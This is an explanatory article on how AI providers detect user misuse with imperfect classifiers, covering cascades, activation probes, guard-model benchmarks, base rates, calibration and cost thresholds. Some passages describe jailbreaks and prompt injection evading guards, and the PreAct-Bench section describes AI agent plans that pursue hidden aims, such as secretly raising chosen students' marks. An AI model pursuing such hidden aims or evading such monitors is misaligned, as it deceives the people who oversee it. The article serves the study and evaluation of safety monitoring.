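# Detecting misuse of deployed language models with imperfect classifiers whose error rates vary across users

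## How do AI providers watch for misuse, and what do their classifiers report?

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, write software and use tools to carry out long tasks. Companies that offer these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, prohibit customers from using them for help with biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, planned violence and many lesser harms. Misuse is any use that breaks the provider's rules against harm, whatever purpose the user states. Staff cannot read millions of conversations a day, so automated classifiers screen them first. A classifier takes a prompt, a response or a whole conversation and estimates how likely it is to be misuse.

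Misuse is hard to detect because people with opposite aims can ask the same question. A vaccine developer and someone building a weapon might both ask how to get a higher yield from a culture of a dangerous virus, and the weapon builder would have every reason to sound like a vaccine developer. The vaccine developer may need the answer because making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Drug research can also involve studying harmful substances. For example, the blood-pressure medicine captopril came from work on the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

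Someone who asks a model to scan a range of network addresses for machines with known flaws could be a company's security team doing a routine check of its own network, or a criminal looking for a way into someone else's. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, had to distinguish between such uses when they built a classifier at the AI developer Reflection AI. They treated writing security patches as always harmless, and stealing passwords or releasing worms (programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine) as always harmful. They counted network scanning and penetration testing, which is a staged break-in to find weaknesses, as harmful only when the purpose was harmful. No classifier can determine from the text who owns the network if the conversation never reveals it.

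### One conversation in a production system

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It is the first model the company rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, describes the checks on the model's use. A user might ask for help troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, which OpenAI lists as an example of laboratory help it restricts.

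As a first barrier, OpenAI trains the model to refuse disallowed requests. If the model starts to answer, classifiers are the next barrier. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers monitor the numbers the model computes internally as it produces each word. If these numbers suggest that harmful text may be coming, the system pauses the output and runs a separate check on the content. If the check confirms harm, the system stops generating text. Otherwise the output resumes, so a false alarm on an innocent question causes a short delay.

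Every conversation also goes through a monitor with two tiers. The first tier is a fast topical classifier that checks only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. The virologist will set it off, and a student with biology homework may well do so too. A classifier flags content when its score passes the threshold at which the provider acts. A flag at this tier is very weak evidence of misuse, and it sends the content to the second tier, a "safety reasoner". OpenAI trained this language model to place a response in a written taxonomy of threats, and it blocks the response if the category is high-risk. A system in which a fast classifier reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one is called a cascade. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also uses a cascade, and escalates content flagged at the first stage where an older design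 would have refused.

All of that happens while the user waits, and account review comes later. Accounts that reach set risk levels in monitoring go to deeper automated review and in some cases to a person, who can look for patterns over time, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together or repeated requests for laboratory steps that the policy prohibits. The consequences range from extra monitoring to a ban. Some cases reach reviewers by other routes. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with digital fingerprints of known material) alongside classifiers, and gives users a way to appeal.

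The results of the slow steps affect the fast ones. For accounts it assesses as higher risk, OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of security requests and gives its monitors more context to read, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A mistaken flag can therefore change how the model later responds to the flagged user. OpenAI also warns that the checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Some of these interruptions come from a separate monitor that looks for the model exceeding its instructions, rather than for misuse by the user.

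### Kinds of classifier and their outputs

Early systems for detecting toxic language and hate speech used fairly small models with a final layer that sorts text into categories. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes how guard models, which are language models used as classifiers, displaced them. Some developers train a model specifically for this task. Meta, for example, made Llama Guard by further training its Llama 2 model on a list of harm categories so that it could classify both prompts and responses. Others prompt a general-purpose model, the same kind that answers customers, with a question such as "is this request harmful?"

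An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity instead of the text. The main model has already done the heavy computing, so the probe adds very little. Alfano and colleagues built one with about 350,000 adjustable parameters for Beam-501B-A23B, a model with hundreds of billions. It gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a harm score between 0 and 1, and raises a flag at the first token whose score passes the threshold. It slowed the model's output by 0.6% when the model served 64 users at once with one extra graphics processor.

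Probes are cheaper than language models but used to be less accurate, so developers often paired the two. That gap is closing. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general model reading the text. Some of that lead may arise because the probe learned from labels produced by the same team's annotation system. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar result for Google's models, with probes outperforming language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

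These classifiers report in different forms:

- **A label.** Most guard models answer "safe" or "unsafe", often with a harm category. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a middle label, "controversial", and the operator decides whether to treat it as harmful.
- **A score.** A probe gives a number from 0 to 1. An operator can ask a general model for a number from 0 to 100, or can compute one from how strongly a guard model leaned towards the word "unsafe".
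- **A probability.** This is a score with a promise attached: of all the cases scored 20%, one in five really is misuse. Agreement of that kind between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration.

The probe from Alfano and colleagues outputs a score between 0 and 1 that can rank conversations from least to most suspicious, but converting that score into a probability of misuse requires further information about the traffic. The training gave harmful and harmless passages equal weight, whereas harmless ones are far more common in real traffic, so a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of misuse.

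### Four outcomes

Once a provider fixes a threshold, each conversation ends up in one of four cells. Imagine 100 conversations, 10 of which are misuse, and a classifier that flags 17 of the 100:

| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 8 (true positives) | 9 (false positives) | 17 |
| **Not flagged** | 2 (false negatives) | 81 (true negatives) | 83 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

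Four rates come out of this table.

- **Prevalence**, or the base rate, is the share of conversations that are in fact misuse: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- **The true-positive rate**, also called recall or the detection rate, is the share of misuse that the classifier flags: 8 of 10, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the false-negative rate.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
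- **Precision** is the share of flags that are real misuse: 8 of 17, or 47%.

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags, while precision is the share of flagged conversations that are misuse. Here the classifier flags one harmless conversation in ten, but more than half of its flags are wrong. Precision also depends on how common misuse is, so precision measured on a test set that is half misuse is a poor guide to precision on live traffic, where misuse is rare.

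Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A lower threshold catches one or both of the missed cases but also flags more of the 81 harmless conversations. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

### Specialised products against general models

Companies that build on someone else's model often buy or download a ready-made guard, and for some time nobody independent had compared many of them. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) used a benchmark called BELLS to compare five specialised products and six general models. They tested them on 990 plain prompts, some harmful, some harmless and some borderline, and on more than 5,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a request to get it past safeguards. The general models got no special training, only a short instruction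 to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

All six general models ranked above all five products. GPT-4 ranked first, catching about 87% of harmful prompts, whether plain or disguised, and flagging 1.5% of harmless ones. The best product, NVIDIA's NeMo, caught between 80% and 86% of harmful prompts and flagged 19% of harmless ones. NeMo was itself an older general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. The weakest general model, Mistral Large, led NeMo by 0.825 to 0.820 on the overall score, which is well within the margin of error.

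LLM Guard caught about 80% of the disguised prompts, but when the same kinds of harmful question came undisguised, it caught none in nine of eleven harm categories. It had apparently learned to recognise jailbreaks rather than harmful content. (The paper's summary table seems to have its two detection columns swapped, but the results by category make the correct order clear.) The "bitter lesson" in the title is an older idea in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake specialised, hand-built ones.

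A year later, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers and found that this lesson held only in part, because specialised guards had caught up with general models on plain harmful requests. Qwen3Guard, a specialised guard, detected 94.9% of these requests, flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, and took 0.19 seconds per prompt. The best general model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, detected 93.5% with a false-positive rate of 0.3% and took 0.72 seconds. The difference in detection was not statistically significant, so speed was the main reason to prefer Qwen3Guard.

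General models still outperformed the dedicated products on jailbreaks, where the products' earlier weakness led to false alarms. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests in a jailbreak-style wrapper. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%. Newer general models improved mostly by raising fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless wrapped requests, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while the two detected about the same share of attacks. Two dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, but the general models were instructed to look for harm, not injection.

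Neither kind is better for all traffic, so the choice depends on what the provider receives. Both benchmarks also leave out much of what matters to a large provider. They use single prompts or single exchanges, not long conversations, and neither covers the in-house monitors of the big AI companies. Waibl and colleagues deliberately limited the plain requests in BELLS-O to unambiguous ones, which excludes questions like the vaccine developer's. A sample of 300 harmless prompts is also too small to distinguish a false-positive rate of zero from one of half a percent, which would mean 50,000 false flags for every 10 million harmless conversations.

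Most figures on in-house monitors come from the providers. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the predecessor of Astra, OpenAI reported that its two-tier monitor caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a test set it had deliberately made difficult. The system card's table gives only recall, not the false alarm rate. The nonprofit SecureBio measured both for biology, testing the whole safeguarded system, including the model's own refusals. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.7% of the benign ones, up from 1%.

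### What exactly is being counted

Providers calculate classifier rates using at least three units. A **message** is one prompt or one response. A **conversation** is the whole exchange, which in agentic work can run to hundreds of steps. An **account** is everything one customer does over weeks or months. The same classifier has a different false-positive rate for each unit. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and the errors are independent, then a harmless conversation of 20 messages has about a 2% chance of at least one false flag. Misuse can also be visible at only some of these levels. For example, OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who spread individually permissible steps over several sessions and accounts.

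A prompt and its response can deserve different verdicts. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven small and mid-sized open models. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe, so a classifier that reads only prompts would mostly block exchanges whose responses would have been safe. This is a reason not to block based on the prompt alone, though a malicious request that got a safe response may still be useful evidence about the account that sent it.

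The meaning of a provider's figure from live traffic also depends on what is counted. When a classifier fires on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic put the rate of these fallbacks at under 5% of sessions when the model came out. This is a flag rate, which differs from a false-positive rate even when nearly all users are harmless, because it counts correct flags together with false ones. In the table above, the flag rate was 17 in 100, while the false-positive rate was 9 in 90. A refusal rate is even harder to interpret because it combines blocks by classifiers with refusals by the model itself.

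Providers block some harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and it describes a "safety margin" of blocked requests that are very likely benign. It counts blocks inside this margin as false positives, but not blocks of professional virology or toxicology questions. It treats those questions as dual-use and means to stop them for ordinary accounts, even though most people who ask them are presumably scientists. Verified researchers can get looser limits through trusted-access programmes. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and in its tests biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable there.

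## How likely is a flagged conversation to be misuse?

Take a provider that handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of which are misuse, so prevalence is 1 in 100,000. Its classifier has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, which means that it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 2,000. These are made-up round numbers, but they show what happens when a fairly good classifier looks for something very rare:

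| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | about 5,000 | about 5,090 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | about 9,994,900 | about 9,994,910 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,090 flags are real misuse, so precision is 1.8%. A reviewer who opened flagged conversations at random would read about 56 harmless ones for each real case. Precision is this low because only 0.001% of all conversations are misuse. A flag is still very informative, since it raises the chance that a conversation is misuse almost 1,800-fold.

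### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move a probability, and it is simplest when written with odds. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Write M for misuse, H for harmless and F for a flag. The chance that a conversation is both misuse and flagged is the same whichever of the two facts comes first in the calculation:

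P(M | F) × P(F) = P(F | M) × P(M)

Here P(M | F) is the probability of misuse given a flag, and P(F | M) is the probability of a flag given misuse. The same equation holds for harmless conversations:

P(H | F) × P(F) = P(F | H) × P(H)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(F):

P(M | F) / P(H | F) = [P(M) / P(H)] × [P(F | M) / P(F | H)]

The left side is the posterior odds, which are the odds of misuse given the flag. The first bracket is the prior odds, which depend only on prevalence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a flag is if the conversation is misuse than if it is harmless. It equals the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate.

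In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 99,999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.0005, or 1,800. Multiplying them gives odds of about 1 to 56, which is a probability of 1.8%, as in the table.

The absence of a flag is evidence against misuse. The classifier leaves 10% of misuse conversations and 99.95% of harmless ones unflagged, a likelihood ratio of about 0.1. An unflagged conversation therefore has about a one in a million chance of being misuse.

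### A higher false-positive rate for one group

Suppose that 1 million of the 10 million conversations come from people writing in a language the classifier handles badly, and that its false-positive rate for them is 0.5%, ten times the rate for everyone else. Suppose also that misuse is as common among them as elsewhere, so 10 of their conversations a day are misuse. The classifier catches 9 of those and also flags about 5,000 harmless ones. For this group, the likelihood ratio is 180 instead of 1,800, and precision is about 0.2% instead of 1.8%.

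The other 9 million conversations produce 81 true flags and about 4,500 false ones. One tenth of the traffic now accounts for more than half of the false flags. A provider that looked only at the totals would see 90 true flags among roughly 9,600 and calculate a precision of 0.9%. That is about half the true precision for most users and five times that for the group with the higher error rate.

Precision in the group would match precision elsewhere if misuse were ten times as common in the group. A provider would need evidence before assuming such a difference, and misuse rates this low are hard to measure.

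### The base-rate fallacy

When people judge by intuition whether a positive test result is correct, they tend to focus on the test's accuracy and neglect how rare the condition is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

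Axelsson then applied the argument to software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a site with a few dozen computers that together write a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belonged to an intrusion. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, even a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of only about 2%. To reach 66%, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

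The detection rate mattered much less. At the same very low false-alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would still have a precision of 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limited the usefulness of such a system more than missed attacks did.

The same holds for the language-model provider. Catching all 100 cases of misuse instead of 90 would raise its classifier's precision from 1.8% to 2.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would raise it from 1.8% to 15%. For half of the flagged conversations to be misuse, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million.

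Axelsson also worried about how false alarms affect the person who receives them. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. His site had one security officer, who probably had other duties. A company that runs a cascade is in a better position, because earlier false alarms do not change how its second classifier judges the next conversation.

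### Likelihood ratios in published tests

A likelihood ratio of 1,800 is far higher than those found in public tests of guard models. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared models with each threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe items. The guard model it introduces caught 78.6% of harmful requests, more than any other model in the comparison. Dividing 78.6% by 5% gives a likelihood ratio of about 16. If the same rates held on the 10 million conversations, the model would raise about 79 true flags and 500,000 false ones. A stricter threshold would usually give a higher likelihood ratio but miss more misuse. At the same 5% limit, Reflection AI's activation probe had a likelihood ratio of about 19, though the harmless sessions in that test were deliberately difficult.

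The usual summary scores can hide such differences. F1, for example, combines precision and recall on the test set into a single number. A DeepSeek model almost matched Iris Content Guard's F1 for requests (88.5% versus 88.8%) but caught only 46.6% of harmful requests at the 5% limit.

Another common summary, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. It does not depend on prevalence, so a detector can do well on it and still have low precision when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector had an area of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 7.6% when 2% of cases were attacks, and would be 0.4% if only 0.1% were. Both precisions correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 4.

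Some recent evaluations calculate precision at the prevalence expected in use. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) did this for language models that judge whether another model's answers hide a manipulative intention, and found that GPT-4.1's precision fell sharply when such answers made up 5% of the total. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), reports precision at 1%, 5% and 10% prevalence. Since operators rarely know the true prevalence, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range.

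### PreAct-Bench

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), by researchers at King's College London and elsewhere, sets pass marks at an assumed base rate. It tests monitors of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps), not monitors of users. The researchers had GPT-5-mini write 1,000 paired plans covering academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. Both plans in a pair tackle the same task, but one is honest and the other serves a hidden aim.

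In one example, a professor has to make grading fairer in a course with more than 300 students. The dishonest plan begins with a meeting of teaching assistants, a clearer marking scheme and a final check by the professor, who later uses that check to raise the marks of chosen students. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to judge where the plan is heading. Three of 15 models got this example right.

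The researchers took a base rate of 8%, roughly the share of malicious requests in public collections of chatbot conversations. They acknowledge that this is only a stand-in for how often agents misbehave. At 8%, a monitor that catches 90% of bad plans and clears 90% of good ones has a precision of 44%. To pass, a monitor had to miss no more than 25% of the unethical plans and reach a precision of at least 70%, which the researchers call lenient. No model met both marks overall:

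| Monitor | Unethical plans missed | Precision at an 8% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.1% | 89.6% |
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% |

The first of these failed by less than two percentage points, and a few models passed in individual areas. GPT-5.4, for instance, missed 22% of the unethical academic plans and raised no false alarms in that area. Gemma3-27B had the highest F1 on the evenly balanced test set of any model except GPT-5-mini, which had written the plans, but at a base rate of 8%, about two in three of its flags would be wrong.

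An 8% base rate is also 8,000 times the prevalence in the running example. GPT-5.4's perfect precision means it raised no false alarms, but the set is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of 0.3%. With that rate, its precision would still be about 95% at a base rate of 8%, but only 0.2% at the running example's 1 in 100,000.

### The score as evidence

A classifier's score carries more information than a flag, which only records that the score passed a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on data that is half harmful, and its scores are well calibrated on such data. A score of 0.99 then means the odds of harm are 99 to 1. Since the prior odds in that data were 1 to 1, the likelihood ratio is also 99. If the prevalence of misuse in deployment is 1 in 100,000, the prior odds are 1 to 99,999. Multiplying by 99 gives odds of 99 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.1%.

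The table shows what other scores from this classifier would mean at three levels of prevalence:

| Score | Likelihood ratio | At 8% | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 8% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 44% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 90% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.99999 | 99,999 | 99.99% | 99% | 50% |

When misuse is this rare, nearly all the scores that matter lie between 0.999 and 1. A system that rounds scores to two decimal places records all of these as 1.00 and so loses the distinctions a provider most needs.

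LLaDA-Guard, a recent guard model described in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), is designed to produce a likelihood ratio. It compares how well each label explains the text, instead of predicting the label from the text. To do this, it hides parts of the text and estimates how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. The score is the difference between the logarithms of the two estimates, or the log-likelihood ratio. The standard conversion of this score into a probability assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If 1 in 100,000 texts were unsafe, an operator would first have to subtract 11.5 from the score, so a score of 11.5 instead of 0 would mean even odds.

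### Correcting a score for prevalence

The general correction works for any share of harmful data in training. Let p be the classifier's score, π₀ the share of harmful examples in its training data and π₁ the prevalence in live traffic:

corrected odds = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − π₀) / π₀] × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

The first term turns the score into odds. The second removes the prior odds of the training data and leaves the likelihood ratio. The third applies the prior odds of the live traffic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives an equivalent method, which multiplies the probability of each class by its share of the live traffic divided by its share of the training data, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

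The likelihood ratio implied by a classifier's score depends heavily on how much of its training data was harmful. A score of 0.9 implies a ratio of 9 if half the training data was harmful, and 81 if only 10% was.

The formula assumes that only the share of harmful content has changed. Harmful conversations must still look like the harmful training examples, and harmless ones like the harmless examples. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift, and distinguishes it from changes in the content itself and changes in what counts as each class. A provider causes the last kind of change when it rewrites its rules, because the new rules may count previously harmless text as misuse.

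A change in the mix of harmless content can alone invalidate the correction. If 20,000 of the 10 million daily conversations come from professional penetration testers, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of those and 0.03% of the rest, it produces about 5,000 false flags, as before. If the testers' traffic then triples, false flags rise to about 9,000 and precision falls from 1.8% to 1%, although neither prevalence nor the classifier has changed.

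*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports the same effect in tests. Several detectors flagged deliberately difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones, and precision depended as much on the mix of harmless cases as on how often attacks occurred.

The mix of harmful content can change too. If a new jailbreak spreads and the classifier catches only 45% of misuse instead of 90%, the likelihood ratio of a flag halves. The ratio can also differ between groups of users. A single correction for all traffic uses the average ratio, so it will be wrong for any group whose harmless conversations are flagged more often than average.

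### Measuring and repairing calibration

The correction also relies on the original score being calibrated. Testers usually check this with a reliability diagram. They sort conversations into bins by predicted probability of misuse, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot the fraction in each bin that are actually misuse against the bin's average predicted probability. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If only 70% of the conversations scored around 95% are misuse, that point falls below the diagonal, which means the classifier is overconfident in that range.

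*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) uses a reliability diagram to show the effect of prevalence. On simulated data, the curve for a classifier calibrated at one prevalence moved off the diagonal when the prevalence changed. Correcting for the new prevalence returned the curve almost exactly to the diagonal, because the simulation changed only the share of each class.

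Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions. Suppose a guard model makes 1,000 predictions that fall into two bins. The first bin has 700 predictions with an average confidence of 97%, and 85% of them are right. The second has 300 with an average confidence of 70%, and 65% of them are right. The gaps are 12 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 5, or 9.9 points.

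Average calibration error is a poor guide when misuse is rare. If the provider's classifier gave all 5,090 flagged conversations a 99% probability of misuse when the true figure was 1.8%, it would be off by 97 points. But flagged conversations make up only 0.05% of the traffic, so this gap would add just 0.05 points to the average. The classifier would seem well calibrated even though its probabilities were far too high for the conversations that reviewers see. Testing it on a balanced set avoids this problem, but the results then depend more on the prevalence correction.

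Temperature scaling is a common fix for overconfidence. The operator divides the logarithm of the odds by a number T, the temperature, chosen so that the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1) becomes about 0.91 (odds of about 10 to 1). Scaling doesn't change the ranking of conversations or which ones are flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

Such a change matters just as much after the prevalence correction. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log odds stays the same size when the prevalence changes. Suppose a provider uses a likelihood ratio of 99 when the correct value is 10. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, it would expect about one real case in every 1,000 flagged conversations but find about one in 10,000.

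### How well calibrated guard models are

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. The researchers consider anything above 10% poor. In the examples they plotted, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

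A model can classify prompts well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had the highest F1 of the models tested, 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. Calibration error also varied widely between datasets. The original Llama Guard's was 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another, which consisted of harmful requests. Some of that gap probably comes from differences in the datasets' share of harmful content, for which the results were not adjusted.

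A single word could greatly change some models' safety scores. Llama Guard assigned a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe, and a prompt consisting only of the word "unsafe" an 18.2% probability.

Liu and colleagues tried several fixes, and none worked in every case. Temperature scaling, with T fitted on one small dataset and applied to the others, lowered the average error on responses for most models but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. Another method measures a model's bias on a blank input and cancels it out. This lowered the error on prompts for most models but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

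Newer guard models classify better but are still poorly calibrated. In 2026, Lek and colleagues compared 13 models, including their own, on seven datasets. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, yet its average calibration error was 13.8%, compared with 10.9% for WildGuard and 8.8% for LLaDA-Guard, the lowest of the 13. Qwen3Guard also made overconfident errors, meaning wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, at a substantially higher rate than LLaDA-Guard. These errors do the most harm when a provider acts only on very high scores.

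On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, Qwen3Guard 8B and WildGuard had calibration errors of about 24%, against 15% for LLaDA-Guard. Even LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged 12% of these prompts. Users whose ordinary work involves dangerous-sounding words would therefore get more false flags and less reliable scores.

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, set a harder task. A guard had to use only the first ten tokens of a response to estimate the chance that the full response would be unsafe. For a reference value, they let the model continue from the same point 16 times and counted how many continuations an automated judge labelled unsafe. Across three language models and three datasets, Qwen3Guard's calibration error ranged from 14% to 27%. The error of ProbGuard, which they had trained for this task, ranged from 0.7% to 9.9% and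 was the lowest in eight of the nine combinations.

ProbGuard leads partly because the researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of estimate, made by the same judge, whereas most of the other guards were built to classify existing text. For the same reason, the ProbGuard figures cannot be compared with those of Liu or Lek. The ProbGuard figures also give only the size of the errors, so Qwen3Guard may have overstated the risk in some of these cases and understated it in others.

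## How sure must a provider be before it acts?

In the running example, a flagged conversation has a 1.8% chance of being misuse. Whether that is enough to act on depends on what the provider would do and how much harm each kind of mistake would cause.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a conversation is misuse, C_FP the cost of acting on a harmless conversation and C_FN the cost of ignoring a harmful one. A provider that acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. A provider that does nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is therefore cheaper when

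p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the provider doesn't have to put a price on either.

Suppose a provider uses a fallback, where a less capable model answers flagged requests, and thinks that ignoring a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as giving a harmless user the weaker model. The fallback is then justified when the probability of misuse is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A flag that implies a 1.8% probability easily passes that threshold. A wrongful ban does much more damage, because the user loses the whole service and perhaps work stored in it. If ignoring misuse is only 10 times as bad as a wrongful ban, the threshold for a ban is 1/11, or about 9%, and 1.8% is well below it.

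If each needless fallback counts as one unit of harm and each missed case of misuse as 1,000, doing nothing results in 100,000 units a day. Falling back on every flag results in about 15,000, with 5,000 from fallbacks for harmless users and 10,000 from the ten cases the classifier misses. For bans, if each wrongful ban counts as one unit and each missed case as 10, doing nothing results in 1,000 units a day, while banning everyone flagged results in about 5,100.

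C_FN should include only the harm the action would prevent. If the weaker model can still give a malicious user half the dangerous help, a fallback prevents only half the harm, so its threshold doubles to about 0.2%. If a banned user can open a new account the next day, a ban may prevent very little.

The figure of 1.8% is also an average over all flags, and the provider can do better by looking at the scores. Suppose the day's 5,090 flags divide like this:

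| Score | Flagged conversations | Misuse among them | Share that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| Middle | 2,590 | 29 | 1.1% |
| Lowest | 2,000 | 1 | 0.05% |

At the ratios above, a fallback makes sense for the middle group but not for the lowest, where the provider would inconvenience 1,999 harmless users to stop one case of misuse. The highest group passes the threshold for a ban, but banning all 500 would mean 440 wrongful bans a day. A provider that finds this unacceptable must think a wrongful ban is worse than the 10-to-1 ratio implies.

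If the cost ratio is higher than a million to one, the rule calls for a fallback on every conversation, because even an unflagged conversation in the example has about a one in a million chance of being misuse. The classifier then makes no difference. A mass-casualty attack could be many millions of times worse than a needless fallback, but C_FN is an average over all conversations that break the rules, and few of those would lead to such an attack. Nobody knows that average well, so the rule is most useful for checking whether a provider's choices are consistent.

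### False-positive budgets

In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed an approach that doesn't require estimating how much harm each kind of error does. The provider sets a limit on the false-positive rate, then detects as much misuse as it can within that limit. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best way to do this is to flag conversations in order of likelihood ratio, starting with the highest, until the false-positive rate reaches the limit.

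The proof assumes a fixed limit on the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless conversations the provider flags. Flagging a type of conversation adds its share of harmless traffic to that rate and its share of misuse to the detection rate. The likelihood ratio is the second share divided by the first, so the provider should start with the types that have the highest ratio.

The cost rule puts conversations in the same order, because a higher likelihood ratio always means a higher probability of misuse at a given prevalence. The two methods differ only in where they stop. Writing π for prevalence, the cost rule flags a conversation when

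likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π

If the prevalence of misuse is 1 in 100,000, a provider that uses a fallback when the odds are 1,000 to 1 against misuse needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100. Banning a user at odds of 10 to 1 against misuse requires a ratio of about 10,000. A flag in the running example has a ratio of 1,800, which is enough for the fallback but not for the ban.

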